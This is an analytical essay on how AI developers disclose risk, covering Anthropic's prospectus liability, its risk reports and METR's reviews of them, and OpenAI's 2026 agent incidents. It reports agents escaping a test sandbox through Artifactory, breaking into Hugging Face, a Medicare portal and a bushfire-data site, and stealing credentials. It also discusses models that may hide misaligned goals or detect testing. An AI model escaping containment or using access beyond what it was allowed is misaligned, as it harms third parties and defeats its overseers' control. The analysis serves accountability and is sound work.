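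Anthropic's risk section grew from 80 pages in the draft that reporters saw to 93 in the public version, but its share of the document fell from 31% to 28% because the rest grew faster. Comparing the drafts sentence by sentence would be a better test. National Law Review describes a similar method, which looks for additions and deletions that may reflect questions from the SEC, but cautions that some changes reflect new events or management's own choices. An analyst can separate some of these causes once the SEC publishes its correspondence with the company, which it usually does some weeks after completing a review. A probability or an amount that appeared in an early draft but was missing from a later one would be among the best evidence, short of a leak, of a gap between internal estimates and disclosure.

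### Liability for a misleading prospectus

The law is stricter about a prospectus than about most of what a company tells investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, which Rule 10b-5 would require. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

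A company also takes a greater legal risk by leaving something out of a prospectus. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company does not break Rule 10b-5(b) by staying silent on a subject, unless the silence makes another statement misleading. The Court contrasted this with Section 11, which does cover the omission of facts that a company had to disclose. SEC rules require a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky, and the law that protects some forecasts from lawsuits doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to include every danger they could think of, and much less reason to attach a probability that might later look wrong.

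US law protects a company's statements of opinion more than its statements of fact. In Omnicare (2015), a pharmacy company had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion, but that the company need not mention every doubt. In the Court's example, a company could leave out the doubts of one junior lawyer if six senior colleagues had approved the practice.

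Anthropic expresses an opinion of this kind when it tells investors that it judges whether each model is safe enough to release. Hubinger's view would count for more than the junior lawyer's because he is not a junior employee and the subject is his own field. It would count for even more if a survey had shown that most of his colleagues agreed. But he gave his estimate in public before the filing, so Anthropic could argue that investors already knew it. A private estimate that contradicted the filing would be much more dangerous for the company.

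Section 11 also limits buyers' claims to the difference between the offering price and what the shares are worth when they sue, or what they sold them for earlier. If the shares had fallen to $60, someone who paid $83 could claim up to $23. Someone who paid the first-day opening price of $111.50 would have lost $51.50 but could still claim only $23. The company can reduce the amount by proving that something other than the misleading statement caused the fall. Since Anthropic and its shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83, buyers together could recover at most about $81 billion, not counting any extra shares the underwriters sold.

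Buyers must also prove that their shares came from the registered offering, as the US Supreme Court ruled in a 2023 case against the software company Slack. That will become harder as insiders sell their own shares. Anthropic has scheduled about 23 possible dates or events on which some insiders may start selling.

The time limit matters most for catastrophic risk. Buyers must sue within three years of the offering, even if a misstatement is discovered later. If a disaster in 2031 revealed that Anthropic had understated a danger in 2026, buyers could no longer sue under Section 11. The law can deter a company from hiding an incident that will probably come out within months, but it does much less to deter a company from understating the risk of a disaster that may be a decade away.

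People who own no shares also can't use this law to recover for harm done by a model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires such companies to report to shareholders on their public purpose at least once every two years. Anthropic could use that report to publish an estimate of losses to third parties, although Delaware law doesn't require one.

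### What the share price can show

Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, but demand pushed the price to $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, up 17% from the offering price, while the main stock indexes fell by more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The company had by then disclosed the escaped models, the training delay and the FTC's demand, so investors could have read about all three and still paid more than it had expected.

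We can't infer from the share price that investors thought the risks were small. A common way to value a share is to divide next year's cash payment by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate of the payments. With a required return of 10% and growth of 6%, a share is worth 25 times next year's payment. A 1% yearly chance of losing everything is roughly equivalent to raising the required return to 11%, which lowers the value to 20 times the payment. If investors also expect growth of 7%, the value returns to 25 times. Investors who fear ruin but expect faster growth could therefore pay the same price as investors who see no danger and expect steady growth.

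Prices also move too much for anyone to detect a small risk from them. Anthropic lost about 13% of its value, or roughly $250 billion, between the opening and the close on the first day. That is more than the $150 billion obtained by multiplying Hubinger's 10% by the company's value.

Debt could provide a narrower measure, because lenders gain little if a company does very well and lose if it fails. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade and that its junior debt, which the company repays after its other loans, yields about 8.5%. If safe government bonds yielded 4.5%, lenders would be getting 4 percentage points a year for the extra risk. If they expected to lose everything in a default, that would imply a yearly chance of default of no more than about 4%. But this includes every way the company could fail, and an ordinary drop in demand could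 cause a default when it owes $900 billion for computing.

The listing makes a more precise test possible. When Anthropic next reveals a safety incident, an analyst can measure how far its shares move compared with the rest of the market, as New York's expert did for Exxon. This would work only if the incident was news to investors and nothing else important happened to the company that day. Even then, the result would only be investors' estimate of what that incident cost shareholders. If the company had estimated the same cost internally before the announcement, an analyst with access to that figure could compare the two.

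## Safety risk reports and the outsiders who read the full versions

The quoted passages of Anthropic's prospectus describe dangers but don't estimate their size. Anthropic rates some of these dangers in its risk reports, which assess what its models might do and the safeguards against it. It has also let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read unpublished text and question staff about the evidence. METR's reviews therefore offer a rare look at how a developer's public statements about risk differ from what it knows privately, although they compare evidence and arguments rather than dollar amounts.

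### How Anthropic defines the risk

Anthropic publishes a system card with test results for each new model. Its Risk Reports come out less often and cover all its models together, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The 186-page August 2026 Risk Report deals with misaligned models, models that automate research, and models that help people make chemical or biological weapons. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the company didn't include cyberattacks as a main category.

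The misalignment ratings cover only existing models, so they can't be compared directly with Evan Hubinger's estimate, which put the chance of human extinction at more than 10% and covered every developer's models over a decade.

For misalignment, Anthropic defines risk as the total catastrophic harm it expects after safeguards have done their work. For each kind of misalignment, the calculation is:

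risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This is the ordinary expected-cost formula with an extra term for safeguards. Anthropic applies it, in words rather than numbers, to misalignment it knows about and to misalignment it may have missed. It calls the second kind pervasive if it would appear in many situations, and context-dependent if it would appear in so few that tests might not include them.

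| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment | Will safeguards limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Two readers could accept every word in the table and get very different results. If one takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards prevent 60% of the harm, the risk from unknown, pervasive misalignment is 0.4% of the harm it could do. If the other takes them to mean 0.01% and 80%, the result is 0.002%, or 200 times less.

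thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also disputes the "somewhat likely" in the second row. Pervasive misalignment stays unknown only if nobody has detected it, and in that case Anthropic has probably not mitigated it either.

Anthropic's judgments could also all be wrong for the same reason. Many of them depend on the claim that its models are not good at hiding what they do, and the company acknowledges that those judgments would fail if the claim were false. Suppose Anthropic is 95% sure of the claim, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false. The overall chance is then about 0.11%, eleven times the figure Anthropic would get by assuming the claim is true, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false.

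### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic first rated this kind of risk in a pilot report on its summer 2025 models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that report. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in the same words. In both reports it called this "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

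| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | All models, including an unreleased one called Model 2 | Low |

The risk can rise without the rating changing. Anthropic acknowledged an increase in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 but still called the risk "very low". A reader of the table cannot tell whether the step to "low" in August was larger or smaller than that increase.

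The August report covers events up to July 15, nine days before the Opus 5 system card came out, so Anthropic gave two different ratings for almost the same moment. One reason is that the system card rates a single model, while the report also covers Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than the company's best released model. The other is that Anthropic had become less sure of its judgment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic concluded that its arguments still supported "very low" but chose "low" because of the greater uncertainty. That uncertainty can justify a higher rating, because even a small chance that the arguments are wrong can account for most of the expected harm.

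According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one set of tests and hacked real websites three times, or about once per 47,000 instances of access. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old tests after events at OpenAI. If these are the escapes described in the prospectus, the risk report gave the total missing from press accounts of the prospectus.

Anthropic gives no percentage for either rating. METR came closest when it suggested that a staff survey offer "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" as an answer nearer to "very low". That answer concerned whether a model could replace a researcher, not the chance of a catastrophe, and "less than 1%" covers a wide range. If a disaster would cost $5 trillion, a 0.9% chance of it has an expected cost of $45 billion, while a one in 100,000 chance has an expected cost of $50 million. Both are third-party losses,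 since the harm Anthropic defines falls on the world and not on its shareholders.

Readers can at least rank the risks from the wording. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible" and the risk from misalignment "very low", so it apparently thought the weapons risk was greater.

Even that order is reliable only while the definitions stay the same. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic says its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The models might therefore have met the old one. The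 change may be justified, and thezvi considers the new wording reasonable as a main scenario. But readers need to see the results under both definitions, as JPMorgan's investors needed to see both results when the bank changed how it calculated value at risk.

### What METR saw

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on Opus 4.6, including five passages that the public version leaves out. METR also read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses both the missing passages and the report's argument.

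Anthropic said it had removed four passages to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one with little harm to itself. The removed text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

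The answers to METR's questions seem to have mattered more. They led METR to drop three objections and downgrade a fourth, about an automated scan of the training tasks. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had checked those by hand and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. It also said that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems.

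Most of this private information helped Anthropic's case, whereas Meta's leaked documents mostly made Meta look worse. This is partly because METR asked about the report's weak points, and Anthropic had an incentive to send whatever would answer the criticism. METR judged whether Anthropic should have published the five missing passages, but not whether it should have published these answers.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It assessed 15 claims, agreeing with nine and mostly agreeing with five. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. But it found significant problems in the reasoning behind eight of the 15. Its main concern was that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so good behavior in tests may not show how they behave elsewhere.

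METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't often cause serious trouble, but very weak evidence against a 1% yearly chance of disaster.

### From a staff survey to a published claim

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not do the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

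The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three employees said this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

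METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report overstated the result. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 employees below the threshold and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic had published the first round of answers in the Opus 4.6 system card.

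The survey's answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Anthropic could have published the same sentence even if all 15 had believed 40%. Anthropic also rechecked only the answers that implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could lower the reported risk but not raise it, even if an employee had misread the question and answered "unlikely". METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

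METR also objected that the survey introduced its main question by asking about abilities "we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged employees to understate what the model could do.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. Outsiders have much less of this evidence for Model 2, because Anthropic doesn't plan to release it. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on one of Anthropic's tests of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outside review is therefore most valuable for models that are never released to the public.

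### Who set the terms

METR and Anthropic signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic read both reviews before METR published them. Anthropic could remove sensitive information and had a general right to veto publication. It appears to have interfered very little. METR reworded one minor point about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 and made no cuts to the review of automated research. METR could have told readers about any cuts, and Anthropic had allowed it to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if a review had never appeared. But readers can't know whether METR would have written more bluntly without the veto, which METR hopes to remove from future agreements.

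For each report, METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one that took account of Anthropic's changes. After Anthropic revised the report on Opus 4.6, METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what Anthropic improved in response to METR's questions.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a larger role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers Anthropic selects need the trust's approval. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to thezvi and The Next Web. The report contains a review by Claude, which also read an account of an incident that Anthropic redacted from the public version. Claude may well catch errors, but Anthropic trained it and the report is about its safety, so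 its review cannot replace an independent one.

Employees could also notice if the public version of a report misrepresented the full one. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had made the text redacted from the public version available to its technical staff generally, and to an internal team that tests the report's argument. But even the full report might not include every estimate held elsewhere in the company.

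The August report is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic will publish embarrassing facts. It includes a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. thezvi had a somewhat better opinion of the company after reading it, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Only someone with access to the company's other records could check that assumption.

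### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI also publishes system cards, but they are shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. A shorter card gives outsiders fewer claims to check, though it isn't necessarily less candid.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to let METR assess the risks from their internal use of AI. METR had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work. It also wrote the assessment itself, whereas in its reviews of Anthropic's reports it had responded to an argument the company had framed.

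In a joint assessment, a reviewer inside four AI companies could also ask each of them about the same scenario and see which one rated its risks unusually low, much as the researchers compared banks' estimates for the same borrower.

### How much access a comparison needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check AI developers' claims about safety and security using private information, such as staff interviews, records of decisions and figures on how a company divides its computing power. Financial auditors have long done something similar, examining private records and publishing opinions that outsiders can use. Some of the paper's authors work at METR and other organizations that already evaluate AI models, so they may have an interest in seeing more of this work.

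The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more private information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements, and extends the audit to risks across the whole company.
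- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The levels suggest what a comparison of internal cost estimates with disclosures would need, though Brundage and colleagues do not discuss one. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports seem closest to AAL-1, because Anthropic chose most of the documents and METR could not search for others. At that level, an auditor can catch a miscounted survey but would miss an estimate in the finance department that nobody mentioned.

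AAL-2 would probably be enough to find a gap. An auditor who could read budget papers and board minutes and interview the people who wrote them might find a private estimate and compare it with the public one. Showing that no gap exists is much harder and would take AAL-4, because the auditor would have to rule out that the company had hidden an estimate. For now, an outside review that finds nothing should reassure readers only about the records the reviewer saw.

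An auditor can check that 15 employees gave a certain answer, but even with better access could not confirm that a risk is "low" until the developer defined the word. To do that, the developer would have to give the auditor a probability, a period and a measure of harm, even if it kept all three out of the public report.

Audit findings also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that monitoring continue between full audits. The August Risk Report was already a month out of date when Anthropic released it, and the company had launched Opus 5 during that month.

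In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to have outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could read an estimate soon after staff wrote it, before the company knew whether a launch or share sale would depend on it. The German banks' record suggests that such early estimates would be less distorted. But the pledges will help outsiders only if the evaluators can choose which records to read and publish what they find without the company's permission.

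## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

Outsiders can count the days between a developer's discovery of an incident and its first report, though they can only guess what probability it has in mind when it calls a risk "low". Enough dates are public to do this for two incidents in the summer of 2026 involving OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In June, one of its AI agents got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of that access in August and reported it on September 10. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Delay is one of the culpable reasons for a gap between what a company knows and what it discloses, and it is the easiest to measure because the analyst doesn't have to estimate an amount of money.

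### The attack on Hugging Face

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI traces the attack to tests of how well its models could exploit software flaws. Staff ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents could download software packages through a program called Artifactory. They used it to exchange messages, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on its production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

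Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, saying it had reported the breach to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate odd activity in their systems, and on July 20 they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognized from its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own models were probably involved, and told the public on July 21.

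Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 responders traced a suspicious network scan to the tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took that copy of Artifactory offline and told its maker about the flaw the next day. It resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

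The date on which OpenAI "knew" therefore depends on what is being judged. July 20 is a fair starting point for judging whether it told Hugging Face promptly, since nobody had connected the two investigations before then. The starting point is late May or June 27 if the question is whether OpenAI should have warned anyone that its sandbox was leaking. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time. That may be true, but then the problem is how the company shared information internally rather than what it disclosed.

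Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, learned during a total of six days at OpenAI. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But they studied the agents' behavior between June 26 and July 13, and OpenAI's alert came on July 19. Readers must therefore rely mostly on OpenAI's account of when its managers understood what had happened.

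### The Medicare portal

The agent in the Australian case was looking for figures on public spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI wanted it to answer from published statistics. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

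Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a review of old training and test runs, during which its security team had recorded the incident by August 12. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email about 35 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

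| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | June 18 in the United States, June 19 in Australia |
| OpenAI knew | July 20, after an alert on July 19 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI told the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Authorities learned | By July 16, from Hugging Face | September 10 (Services Australia); September 19 (prime minister's office) |
| Public learned | July 16 of the breach, July 21 of OpenAI's role | September 24, from the prime minister |
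| What OpenAI said about cost | No effect on its customers' data or its products | Over $500,000 a day for the wider review |

### The disclosure lag

The disclosure lag is the number of days between a company learning of an event and telling a particular audience, so each audience has its own lag. An analyst should also record the detection lag, the time from the event to the company's discovery of it, because a developer that never searched its records would have no disclosure lag.

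In a third case, OpenAI's agents got into a New South Wales government website in June and reached unpublished historical data on bushfires, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report. OpenAI discovered this on September 29, spent 48 hours reviewing it, told the state government and Australia's signals intelligence agency, and disclosed it on October 2.

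| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling the victim | Discovery to public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 54 days at most | 29 days at least | 43 days at least |
| New South Wales bushfire data | 91 to 120 days | About 2 days | 3 days |

The New South Wales case has the longest detection lag and one of the shortest disclosure lags. A likely reason for the quick notice is OpenAI's new practice of notifying victims before it fully understands a case. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* links the quick notice to new monitoring of models during training, but monitoring in the autumn could not have caught an intrusion in June.

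OpenAI attributed the delay over Medicare to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI's conduct in July partly supports his account, since it took the same approach with Artifactory's maker and reported a software flaw within a day. But in the Medicare case OpenAI had broken into a government computer, and it owed the government more than a report of a flaw. Kwon conceded that the response was not good enough.

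OpenAI's first notice also appears to have been inaccurate, despite the extra weeks it took. In that email, sent on September 10, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But its apology of September 28, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to extracts in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Unless OpenAI used "credentials" in two senses, the first notice understated the breach, and Australia waited at least 47 days for a correct account, rather than 29.

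Hugging Face would have known about its breach whatever OpenAI did, so it would mainly have lost time if OpenAI had reported slowly. Services Australia depended entirely on OpenAI to learn of its breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the agency might never have found the breach without the email. The same delay is more serious when the victim has no other way to learn of the harm, and OpenAI took longer to report in the Services Australia case.

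Australian rules set no deadline for disclosure. California's law on frontier AI sets some, but in Australia the company alone decided whether to disclose, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The magazine reported in November that the Australian government had accepted every recommendation of its review. Developers will have to report incidents immediately, and a new regulator will be able to penalize them. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

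### What the incidents cost

An incident can bring several costs to the developer, and OpenAI appears to have published a dollar figure for only one of them.

| Cost | What OpenAI or others have published |
|---|---|
| Investigation | More than $500,000 a day |
| Monitoring | About 20% more computing, with no dollar figure |
| Lost training time | The length of some pauses, with no dollar figure |
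| Delayed products | No dollar figure |
| Claims for damages | No dollar figure |
| Inquiries and new regulation | No dollar figure |

The $500,000 a day pays for a search through about 50 petabytes of records. Information Age reports that OpenAI uses around 7,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for this work. That comes to about $71 a day per chip, or $3 an hour. This leaves little money for lawyers, outside advisers and staff, so the figure probably covers mainly computing.

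The figure is also a daily rate with no end date. Ninety days would cost $45 million, and a year more than $180 million. The company is checking tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, and by early October it had notified more than 100 organizations. OpenAI published the figure while Australian politicians were criticizing the company for being slow, and a large number helped to explain the delay. Unlike banks, which gain from understating their risks, a company in OpenAI's position may gain from reporting high spending on fixing the problem.

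Third-party losses are harder to find. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI may already have spent more on its review than all the Australian agencies lost, whereas in a catastrophe one would expect third parties to lose more than the company. Hugging Face had more to repair, since the agents had gained administrator-level access to part of its systems.

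Hugging Face could also seek compensation. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. That makes a hostile lawsuit less likely but doesn't rule out a claim, because negligence doesn't require malice. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government opened an investigation as soon as the breach became public. A taskforce is considering whether OpenAI broke the law, and the government has said it may refer the case to the police.

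In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On September 30, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Neither inquiry appears to have produced a finding or a penalty by early October. Axios also reported that the FTC had started its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An analyst therefore shouldn't count the whole expense of the FTC inquiry as a cost of the attack, since OpenAI would have faced some of it anyway.

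If OpenAI sells shares to the public, it could be liable under the Ninth Circuit's rule on hypothetical risks for describing such break-ins as mere possibilities.

### What a costly precaution implies

A company that won't publish an estimate of a disaster may reveal something about it through what it pays to avoid one. Economists call this revealed preference. A precaution is worth its cost only if the expected loss it prevents is at least as large:

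reduction in probability × loss if the disaster happens ≥ cost of the precaution

Dividing both sides by the reduction in probability gives the smallest loss that would justify the decision. Suppose a pause in training costs $500 million and managers believe it cuts the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. They are acting as if the disaster would cost the company at least $500 million ÷ 0.02, or $25 billion. That minimum rises to $500 billion if they believe the reduction is only 0.1 points, and falls to $5 billion if they believe it is ten points. The cost of the pause alone is therefore weak evidence of how large a loss managers expect.

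Like a safety budget, the result doesn't show whose losses the managers were counting. If the minimum exceeded the company's total value, they would have to be counting third-party losses or spending more than shareholders' interests could justify.

A developer's refusal to take a precaution implies a maximum, rather than a minimum, for the cost it assigns to a breach. On June 27 OpenAI's on-call staff let the test run continue. If stopping it would have cost $100,000 and they thought stopping would cut the chance of a serious breach by one percentage point, they acted as if a breach would cost less than $10 million. At $500,000 a day, OpenAI's review would pass that amount in 20 days. The staff probably made no such calculation, and they may have misjudged the probability rather than the cost. But the analysis should include a developer's refusals as well as its pauses, since the pauses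 alone would make it look more cautious than it is.

OpenAI took at least four precautions that might support an estimate.

- On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it.
- In August it paused some training of its most advanced models and added monitoring, which increased its computing needs by about 20%, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of the pause as two weeks.
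- In September it paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.
- It shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

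The August pause is the incident whose cost is easiest to estimate. If it idled 100,000 chips (an invented number) at the $71 per chip per day implied by OpenAI's review, two weeks would cost about $100 million. To justify that cost, the loss OpenAI was trying to avoid would have to be at least $5 billion if managers expected the pause to reduce its probability by two percentage points, or $100 billion if they expected a reduction of 0.1 points. The pause would have cost less if OpenAI put the chips to other work, as it may have done. It could also have cost more, because a two-week delay to a profitable product could exceed the cost of the chips.

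To estimate the cost of the shelved release, an outsider would need to know how long the delay will last and how much profit the new model would have added to what the existing one earns. The cost of the September pause is even harder to estimate because the pause had no fixed end. OpenAI's managers could not have known the full cost when they ordered the pause, so even their own records might not include it. The belief about probability is missing in all four cases, and it matters most because a tenfold error in it changes the implied loss tenfold.

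### Other reasons for the same pause

Even with every input, the inference works only if preventing a disaster is the sole reason for the pause. Otherwise, the analyst has to subtract the pause's other expected benefits from its cost before dividing. In the $500 million example, suppose the company also expects the pause to save $300 million in fines and lost customers. That leaves $200 million to be explained by preventing the disaster, and the minimum loss drops from $25 billion to $10 billion. If the other benefits reach $500 million, the minimum is zero and the analyst can infer nothing about the disaster from the pause.

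OpenAI was aware of such benefits. Its September pause came within about a day of the Australian prime minister's announcement and, according to the Associated Press, soon after the company disclosed that agents had probed US government sites. A company under that much criticism might pause to protect its reputation even if it thought another serious incident unlikely.

Lawyers would have had their own reasons to recommend a pause. OpenAI's outside counsel took part in the response to the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had restarted the run without new safeguards and its agents had then broken into another company, it could hardly have called the break-in a surprise. If that concern motivated the pause, the loss avoided would be a larger penalty for a modest incident. This is a real loss to the company, but not the disaster an analyst wants to value.

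A developer loses less ground by pausing if its competitors slow down too. Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, so OpenAI risked falling behind, which makes OpenAI's decision to pause that month better evidence of concern. By August 31 Anthropic had also halted some outside tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When OpenAI paused again in September, it could therefore expect to lose less ground.

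The commercial explanation fits the shelved release best. Customers will not want to pay for an agent that ignores the limits they set, so OpenAI might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra simply because it was a poor product. The blogger thezvi complains in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that the industry responds to misaligned models only when they cause practical trouble for products it plans to release. If he is right, the delay is evidence of what a bad launch would cost OpenAI, but not much evidence of the harm from losing control of a model.

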